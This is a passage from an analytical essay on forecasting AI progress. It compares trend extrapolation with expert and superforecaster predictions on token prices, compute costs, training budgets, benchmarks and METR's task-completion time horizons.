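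Du finds almost no role for hardware, attributing −0.9% of the cost reduction to it and 103.7% to a residual interpreted as better software and design. But the residual comes from list prices, so it also includes any change in margins. Elsewhere, Du concludes that competition overtook technology as the main reason for falling prices in May 2024. Du chose that date by searching for the strongest break in the series, however, so the p-value of 0.005 overstates the evidence for a break.

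Shrinking margins can lower prices only once. A company that keeps 60% of its price as margin charges 2.5 times its cost. If competition cuts the margin to 20%, it charges 1.25 times its cost, so the price halves with no technical progress. Removing the rest of the margin would lower the price by only another 20%. After that, prices can fall faster than costs only if someone pays for the losses.

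A company can also get the reduction in computation from each software improvement only once. For example, DeepSeek's mixture-of-experts design uses only 37 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters (its internal numbers) for each token, which according to Du cuts the computation per token 18-fold. The algorithmic trend continues only if researchers keep finding new methods of similar value. Hardware progress is slower but has a much longer record.

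A forecaster can allow for this by projecting each source of price decline separately. Suppose changes in margins stop lowering prices after 2026. If hardware and algorithms both keep improving at their recent pace, the price of achieving a fixed test score falls about 450-fold in four years. If algorithmic progress runs at half its recent logarithmic rate, the price falls 43-fold, and with hardware progress alone it falls about fourfold. Most of the difference between large and small forecast declines therefore comes from the assumption about algorithms, which have a shorter record than hardware.

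Electricity and buildings will always cost something, so a forecast of AI prices could include a minimum price. *Dynamic models for clean energy technology diffusion and improvement* (Baumgärtner, 2025), a doctoral thesis at Oxford, reports that such floors appear likely for clean energy and that wind power may soon reach its own. It also found that many published models predicting limits to the growth of solar and wind were not statistically robust. Because solar modellers often set their floors too high, forecasters should base a floor for AI on measured costs and revise it as models use less electricity per answer.

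### Shortages of polysilicon and memory chips

According to pv magazine, a few studies' projections tracked the fall in the cost of large solar plants from 2020 to 2022. But none projected the plunge that followed, when supply chains recovered from the pandemic and the price of polysilicon, the highly purified silicon used to make solar panels, collapsed. High polysilicon prices had temporarily hidden some of the progress in the rest of the product.

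The memory-chip shortage of 2026 may be doing the same to AI, because AI processors need large amounts of fast memory and the shortage raises the cost of new servers. In Lafond and colleagues' data, the price of DRAM, the main type of computer memory, was two and a half times as volatile as that of solar panels. Even so, if yearly changes followed a normal distribution, the price would double in a single year less than once in 500 years. A doubling would suggest that the market had changed in a way the past record doesn't cover.

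The effect on token prices would be much smaller. Suppose memory makes up a quarter of the cost of a server, and servers make up half the cost of answering a request. If memory doubles in price, the request costs 12.5% more. That would slow a yearly price fall of 40% but not reverse it. These shares are illustrative, and a shortage could have a larger effect by limiting how many servers companies can build.

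Rental prices for AI chips should show a shortage sooner than token prices, because renters compete directly for the available chips. Sellers rarely change a model's list price, so a seller short of capacity may tighten usage limits or charge more for its next model. Zhu's index stopped falling in the same year as the shortage, but that is weak evidence of a link, since the index depends mostly on when cheap new models appear.

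A temporary shortage distorts a forecast more when the price series is short. The random-walk method uses the latest price both as the starting point and as one of the two prices that determine the drift, so the forecast multiplies any error in the log of that price by 1 + τ/m, where τ is the forecast horizon and m is the length of the series. With 33 years of solar data, a temporary 20% rise in the latest price raises a four-year forecast by 23%. With the 18 months of Zhu's index, the same rise almost doubles the forecast. A glut would lower the forecast just as severely.

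Forecasters can repeat the calculation with several end dates. If the results differ widely, the forecast depends heavily on the final price. They can also forecast memory separately, using its own decades of data, and add that forecast to the cost of everything else.

### AI prices in 2030

Extrapolation gives good reason to expect that a fixed level of ability will cost less per token in 2030. On Zhu's central series, the chance that the price will be higher in July 2030 than in July 2026 is 1% to 8%, depending on volatility. If shocks carry over as strongly as they do in the older technologies, the chance is 5% to 15%. These figures assume that the index is accurate and that the forces behind the past trend continue.

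The method can also estimate when a price will cross a level that matters to a buyer. Farmer and Lafond used it to compare solar panels with a hypothetical competitor that cost a third as much in 2013 and, on average, didn't get cheaper. Solar had an even chance of being cheaper by about 2024. By the same method, an AI service that now costs three times what a business can afford would have a 74% to 86% chance of becoming affordable by July 2030. This assumes that the service uses the same number of tokens, the business needs no better performance, and the seller passes on the whole fall in price.

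How far prices will fall is much less certain, because it depends heavily on which price series is used. If the price at a fixed test score keeps falling fivefold a year, the lower of Gundlach and colleagues' headline rates, it will be 0.16% of today's price after four years, compared with 13% on Zhu's central series. Rates vary widely even within Zhu's data. For 56 models with usage records from one marketplace in 2025, the price at constant ability fell by 86% a year, or by 95% when the models were weighted by usage. A forecast should state which price it means before it gives a range.

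None of these series can be used to forecast the price of running the best model in 2030, which depends partly on developers' budgets, or the price per completed task, which still lacks a reliable history. They can't be used to forecast profits either, because list prices don't show what discounts companies give or how much they spend on serving each request.

Regular measurement would narrow the range fairly quickly. If somebody maintains Zhu's index until July 2028, it will contain 42 monthly changes, and July 2030 will be only two years away. If volatility stays the same, the 95% interval for July 2030 will then be less than half as wide on a log scale as it is now.

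## How forecasts of AI progress have fared

Anyone who extrapolates an AI trend will find specialists who disagree, and must decide how much weight to give them. That decision is easy in hindsight for solar panels, because most specialists expected costs to fall more slowly than they did. AI has a shorter record of forecasts, but enough have come due to check whether forecasters also expected too little progress and whether extending a trend would have been more accurate.

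### The 2022 tournament

The fullest test so far is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The participants were 80 superforecasters, who had strong forecasting records, and 89 experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war, pandemics or existential risk in general. They worked in teams, and the institute rewarded accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments.

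By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability that each group had assigned to four AI results that came about:

| Result | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
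| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Giving 43.5% to the score that occurred is a respectable result, because forecasters have to spread their probability over many possible scores. The olympiad forecasts were much more clearly wrong. On all four questions, the AI experts underestimated progress by less than the superforecasters, who are generalists.

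These four misses are weaker evidence than four independent ones would be, because all of them depended on language models improving quickly after the forecasts closed on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Meng and colleagues had the same worry about their energy comparison.

Developers might also have tuned their models to well-known tests, which would make the progress look larger than it was. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared estimates of models' abilities from benchmarks on which leading AI companies publish their results with estimates from benchmarks on which they don't, and found no statistically significant difference. That doesn't rule out tuning, and Zhu found signs that models had seen some test questions in training. But tuning is unlikely to explain the olympiad result, because the olympiad sets new problems every year.

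The superforecasters also predicted the progress of clean energy and were too optimistic. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the climate experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. The superforecasters expected machines to remove 320,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the climate experts expected 600,000, but the machines removed about 10,000.

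The same pool of superforecasters therefore expected too little progress in AI and too much in clean energy. (The AI experts and the climate experts were different people, so the contrast between their forecasts means less.) General pessimism about technology can't explain both errors. Forecasters who aren't sure how fast a technology will improve may assume a fairly ordinary rate, which is too slow for language models and too fast for carbon removal. It would also have been too slow for solar panels and too fast for nuclear power. If this explanation is right, raising every forecast of progress would improve only the forecasts for fast-improving technologies, and a forecaster would need to know beforehand that AI is one of them.

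The institute also scored two mechanical forecasts on the same questions, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Individual superforecasters and experts did not beat either. The medians of the participants' forecasts were much more accurate than the individual forecasts, but they still did not beat trend extrapolation.

This resembles the energy result, but it is weak evidence about AI. The institute points out that many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, or quantities that changed slowly. A forecast of no change is hard to beat on such questions, but it would have failed badly on all four AI tests.

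### Compute prices and training budgets

Participants in the tournament also forecast the price of computation. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares their answers with forecasts by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. The median superforecaster expected a dollar to buy 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP by the end of 2024. Cotra's 2022 forecast for 2025 was more than five times as high, at 3.8 × 10¹⁸. Part of the gap arises because the tournament question was about retail prices, while Cotra assumed that large companies pay a half to a third of the retail price.

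By 2023, computation was already cheaper than either forecast had predicted, according to Epoch AI's estimates. Some tournament participants started from outdated figures, so they predicted that the cheapest computation in future years would cost more than it already did. The International Energy Agency made much the same mistake in its battery projection.

The forecasts of training budgets missed by more. The median superforecaster expected the computation for the largest training run by the end of 2024 to cost $35 million, and the median expert expected $60 million. In a companion post, Hadshar cites Epoch AI's estimate that the largest run of 2023 had already cost $60 million. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, cost $340 million to train by Du's figures, nearly ten times the superforecasters' median. If no company paid for a larger run in 2025, Cotra's forecast of $1 billion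 for that year was about three times too high.

Some participants explained in their notes that they expected so little because training costs had been stuck at around $10 million for several years, easy money in the technology industry was ending, and developers were running short of text to train on. One participant calculated that the largest run of 2021 would have had to cost between $200 million and $1.5 billion to match the earlier trend, whereas GPT-3 had cost only $4.6 million.

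They were right to reject that trend. Extending it would have implied a $200 billion training run by 2023 or 2024, according to another note. But many of them forecast hardly any growth instead. The superforecasters' median answers for 2024 and 2050 imply that spending on the largest run would double every 8.4 years, or grow by about 9% a year. Epoch AI, extrapolating from past data, used a range of 34% to 91% a year. The analyst who thought in 2011 that solar's learning curve was flattening had made a similar mistake, treating a temporary slowdown as a lasting one.

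Small differences in growth rates become large over decades. Epoch AI built a model to estimate when AI might become powerful enough to make the world economy grow by more than 15% in a year. The median date was 2036 with Epoch's own inputs, 2052 with the experts' figures for spending and algorithmic progress, and 2065 with the superforecasters' figures. It is too early to check these dates, but the superforecasters' starting figure for spending was already too low when the model came out in 2023.

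### The institute's expert panel

Every month, the Forecasting Research Institute surveys a standing panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports a survey from November and December 2025 about LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of very hard programming problems. The median expert expected the best model to solve 14% of the problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 33% of them.

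GPT-5.2 reached a score forecast for 2030 about five years early, on a very small test. A reader's comment under the article points out that the test had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. Earlier models had each solved at most one, but together they had solved three different problems, so GPT-5.2 added two to the problems that some AI could already solve. The experts underestimated the score, though it's hard to say by how many years they underestimated the underlying ability.

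A later question was about the time horizon, which METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures on software tasks. The record at an 80% success rate was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Asked what the record would be at the end of the year, the median expert said 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5, and the median member of the public 3.

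The trend forecast depends on which doubling time the forecaster uses. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated in May 2026 that this horizon was doubling every 4.2 months. There are about 8.4 months between 20 April and the end of the year, enough for two doublings:

1.5 hours × 2^(8.4 / 4.2) = 6 hours

The experts' median of 3.4 hours implies a doubling time of about seven months, roughly the average since 2019. They may have extrapolated too, but from a longer period with slower average progress.

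On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Claude Mythos to its results, with an 80% time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. The experts' median will be right if the record rises by only another 10% by the end of 2026, when the question resolves, so the median will probably prove too low. But a single model doubled the record, so this result is a poor guide to how fast the next few doublings will come.

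The panel's longer-range forecasts imply a sharp slowdown. The median expert expected a model to complete tasks of eight hours or more with 80% success in 2030, the median superforecaster in 2028 and the median member of the public in 2037. Going from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to eight hours in 2030 would mean doubling about every two and a half to three years, instead of every seven months. Starting from the May record, even the slower seven-month trend reaches eight hours in early 2027.

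Medians from separate questions may not be consistent with each other, and some panellists may have had good reasons to expect a slowdown. Still, the pattern resembles the Energy Information Administration's assumptions for solar, in which costs fell quickly for a few more doublings and then much more slowly.

### Biological Anchors

Cotra's 2020 report, *Biological Anchors*, shows how a forecast built explicitly on trends can go wrong. She asked when developers would be able to afford the computation needed to train an AI that could transform the economy. She estimated the amount required from biological comparisons, such as the computation performed by a human brain. She then projected three trends: spending on training, the price of computation, and algorithmic progress. Together they give the growth of "effective compute", the computation used in training multiplied by the gains from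 better algorithms. The forecast date is when effective compute reaches the required amount.

Her model gave a 46% chance that the necessary computation would be attainable by 2050. Her own median date for transformative AI was also 2050, and two years later she moved it to 2040. It is too early to judge those dates, but her projections of the three trends can be compared with what followed.

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors* compares later data with the forecasts of Cotra and Tom Davidson, who published an extended version of her model in 2023. It finds that both came close on spending and the price of computation. But they expected algorithms to improve by about 30% a year, while Epoch AI's later estimate is 200%, a threefold gain. In total, they expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, while Epoch's data imply 10.7-fold growth. Over five years, that difference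 compounds to a factor of more than 200.

Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on a single study of image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, a well-known program from 2012, had halved every 16 months, an improvement of 68% a year. She expected slower progress on a broad goal than on a narrow test that many researchers were working on directly, so she assumed a longer halving time of 2 to 3.5 years, an improvement of 22% to 41% a year.

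Cotra's adjustment was in the wrong direction. The unadjusted trend would also have been too slow, but closer to the later estimate. Later research found that measured algorithmic progress can differ tenfold between tasks and is slower on easy tasks, where researchers have already made most of the simple improvements. Matching AlexNet had become one of these easy tasks. Cotra said she had spent less time on this input than on any other.

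The scoring is also questionable because its totals don't match those in its source, John Crox's *Takeoff speeds update*, a 2025 report card on Davidson's model. Crox estimates that effective compute grows about 2.5-fold a year in the original model and about 12-fold in Epoch's data. The settings he lists imply that the computation in the largest training run would roughly double each year, while Epoch measured growth of four to five times a year. On these figures, Davidson underestimated the growth of computation by about as much as he underestimated algorithmic progress.

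Cotra's own spending forecast has been more accurate. Spending would have to grow 2.9-fold a year to rise from the $4.6 million that GPT-3 reportedly cost in 2020 to the forecast $1 billion in 2025. Epoch measured growth of 2.6-fold a year.

Astral Codex Ten also writes that putting Epoch's numbers into Davidson's model moves its date for artificial general intelligence (AGI) to 2030. In Crox's report card, the new growth rates move the date for full automation of the economy only from 2040 to late 2034. The rest of the shift comes from his assumption that the AI systems of late 2024 could already automate between 1% and 10% of AI research tasks. Crox calls this assumption the more debatable of his two changes.

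Cotra's error also shows why a trend forecast, especially one spanning decades, needs a margin of error for the growth rate itself, as in Farmer and Lafond's formula. Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety group Apollo Research criticised Cotra's model for treating quantities such as algorithmic progress as single values instead of ranges. The model gave a chance of less than 10% to the date that is now a common median forecast. With ranges, it would probably have given early dates a higher chance.

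### Forecasts that ran ahead of events

Trend forecasters have also predicted faster progress than occurred. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec compared the growth of computing power with the power of the human brain and predicted human-level AI by 2010. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Computers did keep getting faster, so Moravec's mistake was mainly to assume that enough computing power would soon produce human-level AI, a step from computation to ability that energy forecasters never had to make.

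Cotra's more recent predictions make a better test because they have short deadlines. In December 2024 she recorded forecasts for the end of 2025, which she later reviewed on the blog Planned Obsolescence. She had expected too much progress on nearly every benchmark. The exception was FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, on which the best score jumped from about 2% to about 24% a week after her forecast.

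Cotra's forecast of AI revenue, by contrast, was too low. The forecasting group that ran the survey put the leading AI companies' annualised revenue at $4.5 billion at the end of 2024. Cotra expected it to reach about $17 billion a year later, but the group put it at $30.5 billion. The 2024 figure may have been too low, since an acquaintance of hers estimated $6.4 billion. The same growth from that figure would have given a forecast of about $24 billion, which is still too low but much closer.

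In January 2026 she forecast that the longest 50% time horizon would grow from 4 hours 49 minutes to 24 hours by the end of the year, doubling about every five months. By March, she wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) that her forecasts for software engineering already felt "much too conservative". She knew the field well and now works at METR, yet she was too optimistic about benchmarks in 2025 and apparently too pessimistic about software engineering in 2026. Lowering her 2026 forecasts to correct for her 2025 errors would have made them worse.

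*AI 2027*, a scenario with numerical predictions for AI progress from 2025 through 2027, also overestimated progress in its first year. Its authors reviewed that year's predictions in early 2026, in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions*. The scenario described extraordinarily fast progress, so actual progress could be slower and still be rapid.

Changes in predicted AGI dates, which people often cite as evidence of bias, show only that forecasters changed their minds. The median date on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, has moved later at some times and earlier at others. Nobody will know which forecasts were more accurate until AGI arrives or the predicted dates pass.

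### Backtests of benchmark extrapolation

A backtest applies the same rule to many past cases, as Nagy and colleagues did for technology costs. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) backtested six ways of extrapolating benchmark scores on 38 language models.

Two of the methods predict a score directly, from either a model's release date or the computation used to train it. They fit an S-shaped curve, because a score can't go below 0% or above 100%:

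score = σ(a × x + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here x is the date or the logarithm of the training computation, and a and b come from past data. The other four methods first draw a straight line from the date or the computation to a general measure of ability, and then an S-shaped curve from that measure to the score. The measure is either an Elo rating, based on which of two models' answers people prefer, or a single number that summarises a model's results across many benchmarks.

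Pimpale and colleagues sorted the models by release date into four groups. They fitted each method to the first group and tested it on the second, then fitted it to the first two and tested it on the third, and so on. The typical errors for frontier models, in percentage points, were:

| Method | From training computation | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
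| Through combined benchmark results | 10.5 | 8.2 |

The two best methods used the release date, which reflects both larger training runs and better algorithms. They therefore don't need a separate estimate of algorithmic progress, the input that Cotra got most wrong.

The backtest is also limited because there are few frontier models and some of the test periods covered only two months. An error of eight points over a few months is a poor guide to how accurate forecasts will be several years ahead. Pimpale and colleagues also cite earlier work by David Owen, who found that the computation used in training predicts average performance across many tasks but not performance on individual ones. A business or regulator that cares about one ability will therefore find it harder to forecast than average performance.

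A February 2025 paper used the Elo method to forecast the best available systems' scores on three benchmarks in January 2026, including 87% on SWE-bench Verified and 66% on Cybench, a set of computer security challenges. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, scored about 81% on SWE-bench Verified, about 6 points below the forecast. It also solved 32 of the 39 Cybench tasks that Anthropic had set up, or 82%, about 16 points above the forecast.

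The method assumed that a perfect score was possible on both tests. Faulty questions lower the highest achievable score, so an S-shaped curve that rises towards 100% will predict scores that are too high near the top. The Cybench error probably has a different cause. Pimpale and colleagues warned that their forecasts might be too cautious because their data came mostly from before reasoning models. They also noted that few people had yet tried to get the best possible results on Cybench. Such effort can raise scores substantially. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with their own simple tools and 62% with the best public setup.

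Their third forecast was for RE-Bench, which tests models on AI research engineering. The central estimate was that models would match the human expert baseline around December 2026, but the 95% interval ran from August 2025 to May 2033. Such a wide interval is reasonable with so few data points, but of little help for planning.

### Which way forecasters err

Broad panels and superforecasters have mostly expected too little from AI, as energy forecasters did from solar. They underestimated benchmark results, the fall in the price of computation and the size of training budgets. Their forecasts often assumed that a fast trend would soon slow. For example, according to one note from the tournament, improvement as rapid as the 44-fold gain in image-recognition efficiency over seven years is "often very hard to sustain".

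The evidence doesn't support extending this to everyone who forecasts AI. The AI experts in the tournament had smaller errors than the superforecasters, and forecasts by people who follow the trends most closely, such as Cotra's and those in *AI 2027*, have missed in both directions. Raising a panel's near-term forecast is reasonable if the panel assumes a slowdown without giving a reason, but that justification doesn't apply to an AI company's forecast.

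Panels may also correct themselves. In 2025 and again in 2026, the institute asked its panellists to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale where 8 is comparable to electricity. Among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The changes are small, but if the ratings kept rising, a fixed correction based on the 2022 tournament would become too large.

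### Trends against people

AI still has no equivalent of Meng and colleagues' comparison of expert and trend forecasts. The tournament came closest, but its result depends heavily on questions unrelated to AI.

The time-horizon question will provide one small test. The experts forecast a record of 3.4 hours at the end of 2026, and extending the recent trend gives 6 hours, so the recent trend will have been closer if the record is above about 4.7 hours. But extending the average rate since 2019 also gives 3.4 hours, so the test can't show whether the experts forecast better than the older trend. If the recent trend is closer, that will show only that the experts gave too little weight to recent data.

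Forecasters disagree about which quantity to extrapolate. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) makes separate forecasts from time horizons, AI companies' revenue and how much AI speeds up coding, and then takes a weighted average. It gives the most weight to the coding speed-up, although time horizons are easier to measure. Choosing the weights takes expert judgement, so the result is partly an expert forecast. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) says that having several trends is useful because forecasters can be more confident when the trends agree and less so when they don't. It also warns that extrapolation can't predict a breakthrough or a plateau, and that nobody knows exactly how benchmark scores relate to general intelligence.

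For forecasts a year or so ahead, the recent trend of a well-defined measure is a sensible starting point, and specialists who depart from it should explain why. Cotra gave plausible reasons for assuming slower algorithmic progress than the trend, but the adjustment made her forecast worse. Hardly any AI forecasts for five or ten years ahead have been scored, whether from trends or from specialists, so the case for preferring the trend over those periods still rests mostly on evidence from energy and other older technologies.

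## Capability trends and the thresholds that matter

Buyers of solar panels wanted electricity, which power stations had been selling them for decades. They couldn't know when solar would become cheaper than its competitors, so the threshold that mattered was a price. Farmer and Lafond could therefore estimate when the falling cost of solar would drop below a competitor's.

In AI, many of the thresholds that matter are abilities, such as running a research project without supervision. The price per completed task is the price of an attempt divided by the success rate, so a task that no system can do has no AI price, however cheap attempts become. Because the price history starts with the first success, forecasters can't use it to predict when that success will come.

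METR, the organisation behind the time horizon, compared what AI models and people spend to achieve the same improvement. It used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a language model as fast as possible. People spent roughly 16 hours, or about $2,500, on each 1% gain in speed. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that six AI models could spend up to $10,000 per run on the same problem. GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no real progress, so a 1% gain from either could not be bought within that budget. Nobody could have predicted from GPT-5's token price when a later model would find a real improvement.

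It can be hard to tell whether a model lacks an ability or is just expensive to use for it. A model that fails 100 attempts out of 100 might still have a success rate of up to about 3%, and if a program can check the answers, a buyer could pay for thousands of attempts. Cheaper tokens make this more affordable, but they don't help when every attempt fails for the same reason, or when checking an answer takes as much skill as producing it.

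### Why test scores run out

The alternative, extrapolating ability itself, usually relies on benchmark scores, which can't exceed 100%, and models approach that limit quickly. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix bugs in real software, the scores that Kaliaperumal collected rose from 49% in October 2024 to 74.9% in August 2025. A straight line through those two points reaches 103% by July 2026.

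The S-shaped curve that Pimpale and colleagues fitted avoids impossible scores. It assumes that the odds of success, s / (1 − s), where s is the score, grow at a steady rate. If the odds had kept growing at the rate seen between those two dates, the score would have reached 91% in July 2026. Claude Opus 5 scored 97% that month. In Kaliaperumal's fit to 14 results, some of them reported by the developers themselves, the odds grow 5.8-fold a year, which would raise a score of 97% to 99.5% a year later. Even if correct, that forecast wouldn't help someone who wants to know when a model can run a software project, because the test contains no such task.

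Developers then move to a harder test, whose scores aren't comparable with the old ones. GLUE, an early test of language understanding, separated good models from bad ones for about two years, and MMLU did so for about four, according to Kaliaperumal. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that no test therefore lasts long enough to show a long-term trend, and that nobody has yet built tests that would challenge much later models. It adds that by 2018 language models had beaten people on a reading comprehension test but were still useless for most tasks.

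### METR's time horizon

METR's solution was to put easy and hard tasks on one scale, the time a skilled person needs to complete them. The method, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes it, works like this:

1. METR assembles over a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with a result that a program can check.
2. It pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt most of the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. For the other tasks it relies on estimates or on times from quality checks.
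3. Each AI model makes six independent attempts at every task.
4. METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time, and reads off the task length at which the chance is 50% or 80%.

The curve is a logistic regression on the logarithm of human time, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains. One way to write it is:

P(success) = σ(b × log₂(h / t))

Here σ is the same S-shaped function as in the benchmark backtest, t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon, meaning the value of t at which it has a 50% chance of success, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon measures how hard a task is rather than how long the model runs, and models usually finish much faster than people. A thousand one-hour maths problems don't make a thousand-hour task, since a thousand people could each do one.

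Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists these 50% horizons:

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

The horizon's growth rate depends on the period measured. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, possibly faster since 2024. After revising its tasks in January 2026, METR (2026) fitted doubling times of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Astral Codex Ten links the acceleration around 2024 to models that spend more computation on reasoning before they answer.

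The estimated doubling time also depends on the choice of tasks. With the old set, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days, and METR thinks the new tasks probably follow a slightly different trend. Solar forecasters also had to choose which years to use, but their unit of measurement, the watt, stayed the same when they added new data.

By early 2026 METR was running out of hard tasks. To locate a model's limit, it needs tasks that the model usually fails, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest in the set. The 95% interval for that model's time horizon ran from about 5 to 66 hours, and METR's David Rein warned that the estimate was very noisy, according to Lee. The longest tasks are also the most likely to have guessed human completion times, as Cotra noted on Planned Obsolescence. METR (2026) reported that a March correction to its curve-fitting lowered recent horizons by up to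 20%. That is about a month of progress at an 89-day doubling time, while the interval for Opus 4.6 covers about 11 months. When METR added the Mythos preview in May, it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), included much longer tasks and some more open-ended ones. The exponential trend continued on tasks with checkable answers, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal (2026), citing The Information in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, gives a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months and says GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

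If a working week means 40 hours, these figures allow a rough test of forecasts based on METR's first results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, had a horizon of 59 minutes. If the horizon had doubled every seven months, it would have been about 6 hours when OpenAI released Astra in September 2026. If it had doubled every three months, the pace for 2024 that Infobae's *Inteligencia artificial* (2025) quotes from *Nature*, it would have been about 67 hours. Forty hours is much closer to the second figure, so the recent trend gave a better forecast than the long-term one, although METR changed its tasks in between.

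Someone could also object that exponential growth must eventually flatten. METR replies that it has seen no slowing. The early part of an S-curve looks exponential, so tiny changes in the data would greatly change the predicted ceiling. That is a fair reason not to fit an S-curve, but it doesn't show that the ceiling is far away.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The other main series covers more than software. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from many benchmarks into one number per model, using the approach of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. In simplified form:

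score = σ(a × (C − D))

C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with ability. Epoch estimates all three together from models' scores. If some models have been tested on both an old benchmark and a newer, harder one, their results link the two, so the index can keep rising after the old benchmark has become too easy.

The index solves part of the saturation problem, but its points have no natural meaning, so predicting what a model with ten more points will be able to do requires comparing the index with something else. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives the rule of thumb that, among the models METR has tested, the 80% time horizon doubles with about every five ECI points.

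Epoch estimates that frontier models have gained 14 points a year since late 2024, while OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). By Naam's rule, the horizon doubles every 4.3 months at the first rate and every 3.7 months at the second. The agreement with METR's recent trend is reassuring, but it isn't independent confirmation because the rule comes from METR's own results.

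Whether the index has sped up depends on which models a forecaster counts. Anthropic's internal version, which includes unreleased models, has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump at Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. Marcus had cited Mythos's closeness to the ECI trend as a reason not to panic. Outsiders have to choose between the complete internal series, which they can't see or check, and a public one that lags behind.

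### Counting doublings to a month of work

Suppose the ability that matters is completing software tasks that take a person a working month, or 167 hours. The time until a model reaches it is:

time = log₂(threshold / current horizon) × doubling time

A month of work, or 167 hours, is 3.4 doublings from 16 hours, the limit of METR's old tasks, and 2.1 doublings from 40 hours, the approximate figure for GPT-6 Astra. The last column of the table shows the extra time needed if the true threshold is ten times higher, at 1,670 hours, or ten working months.

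| Doubling time | From 16 hours | From 40 hours | Extra for a tenfold higher threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 10 months | 6 months | 10 months |
| 131 days | 15 months | 9 months | 14 months |
| 196 days | 22 months | 13 months | 21 months |

If the true threshold is ten times higher than assumed, reaching it takes 3.3 more doublings, regardless of the starting point. This doubles the wait in a forecast that starts at 16 hours and more than doubles it in one that starts at 40 hours. The closer models get to the assumed threshold, the more the forecast date depends on whether that threshold is correct.

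When a threshold is very far away, the growth rate matters more than the threshold's exact location. Cotra's *Biological Anchors* covered about twelve orders of magnitude, or 40 doublings, and Astral Codex Ten found that changing the biological comparison barely moved her dates, while the error in algorithmic progress moved them a great deal. The location matters more now, because forecasters have only a few doublings left to the thresholds they discuss most and no measurement of where those thresholds are. *AI 2027*, for example, guessed that AI would need a horizon of a few weeks to a few months to seriously speed up its own development. If that means three weeks to three months, the uncertainty is two doublings, or 6 to 13 months. Astral Codex Ten warns that the equivalent figure on METR's chart might be completely different.

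In 2025 METR extrapolated its own trend and expected models to reach a time horizon of one working month between late 2028 and early 2031. Starting from 40 hours in September 2026, they would get there in October 2027 even at the slowest rate in the table. METR's range was therefore probably too late, as Naam's solar forecasts were, at least for the kind of tasks METR measures.

### Success half the time

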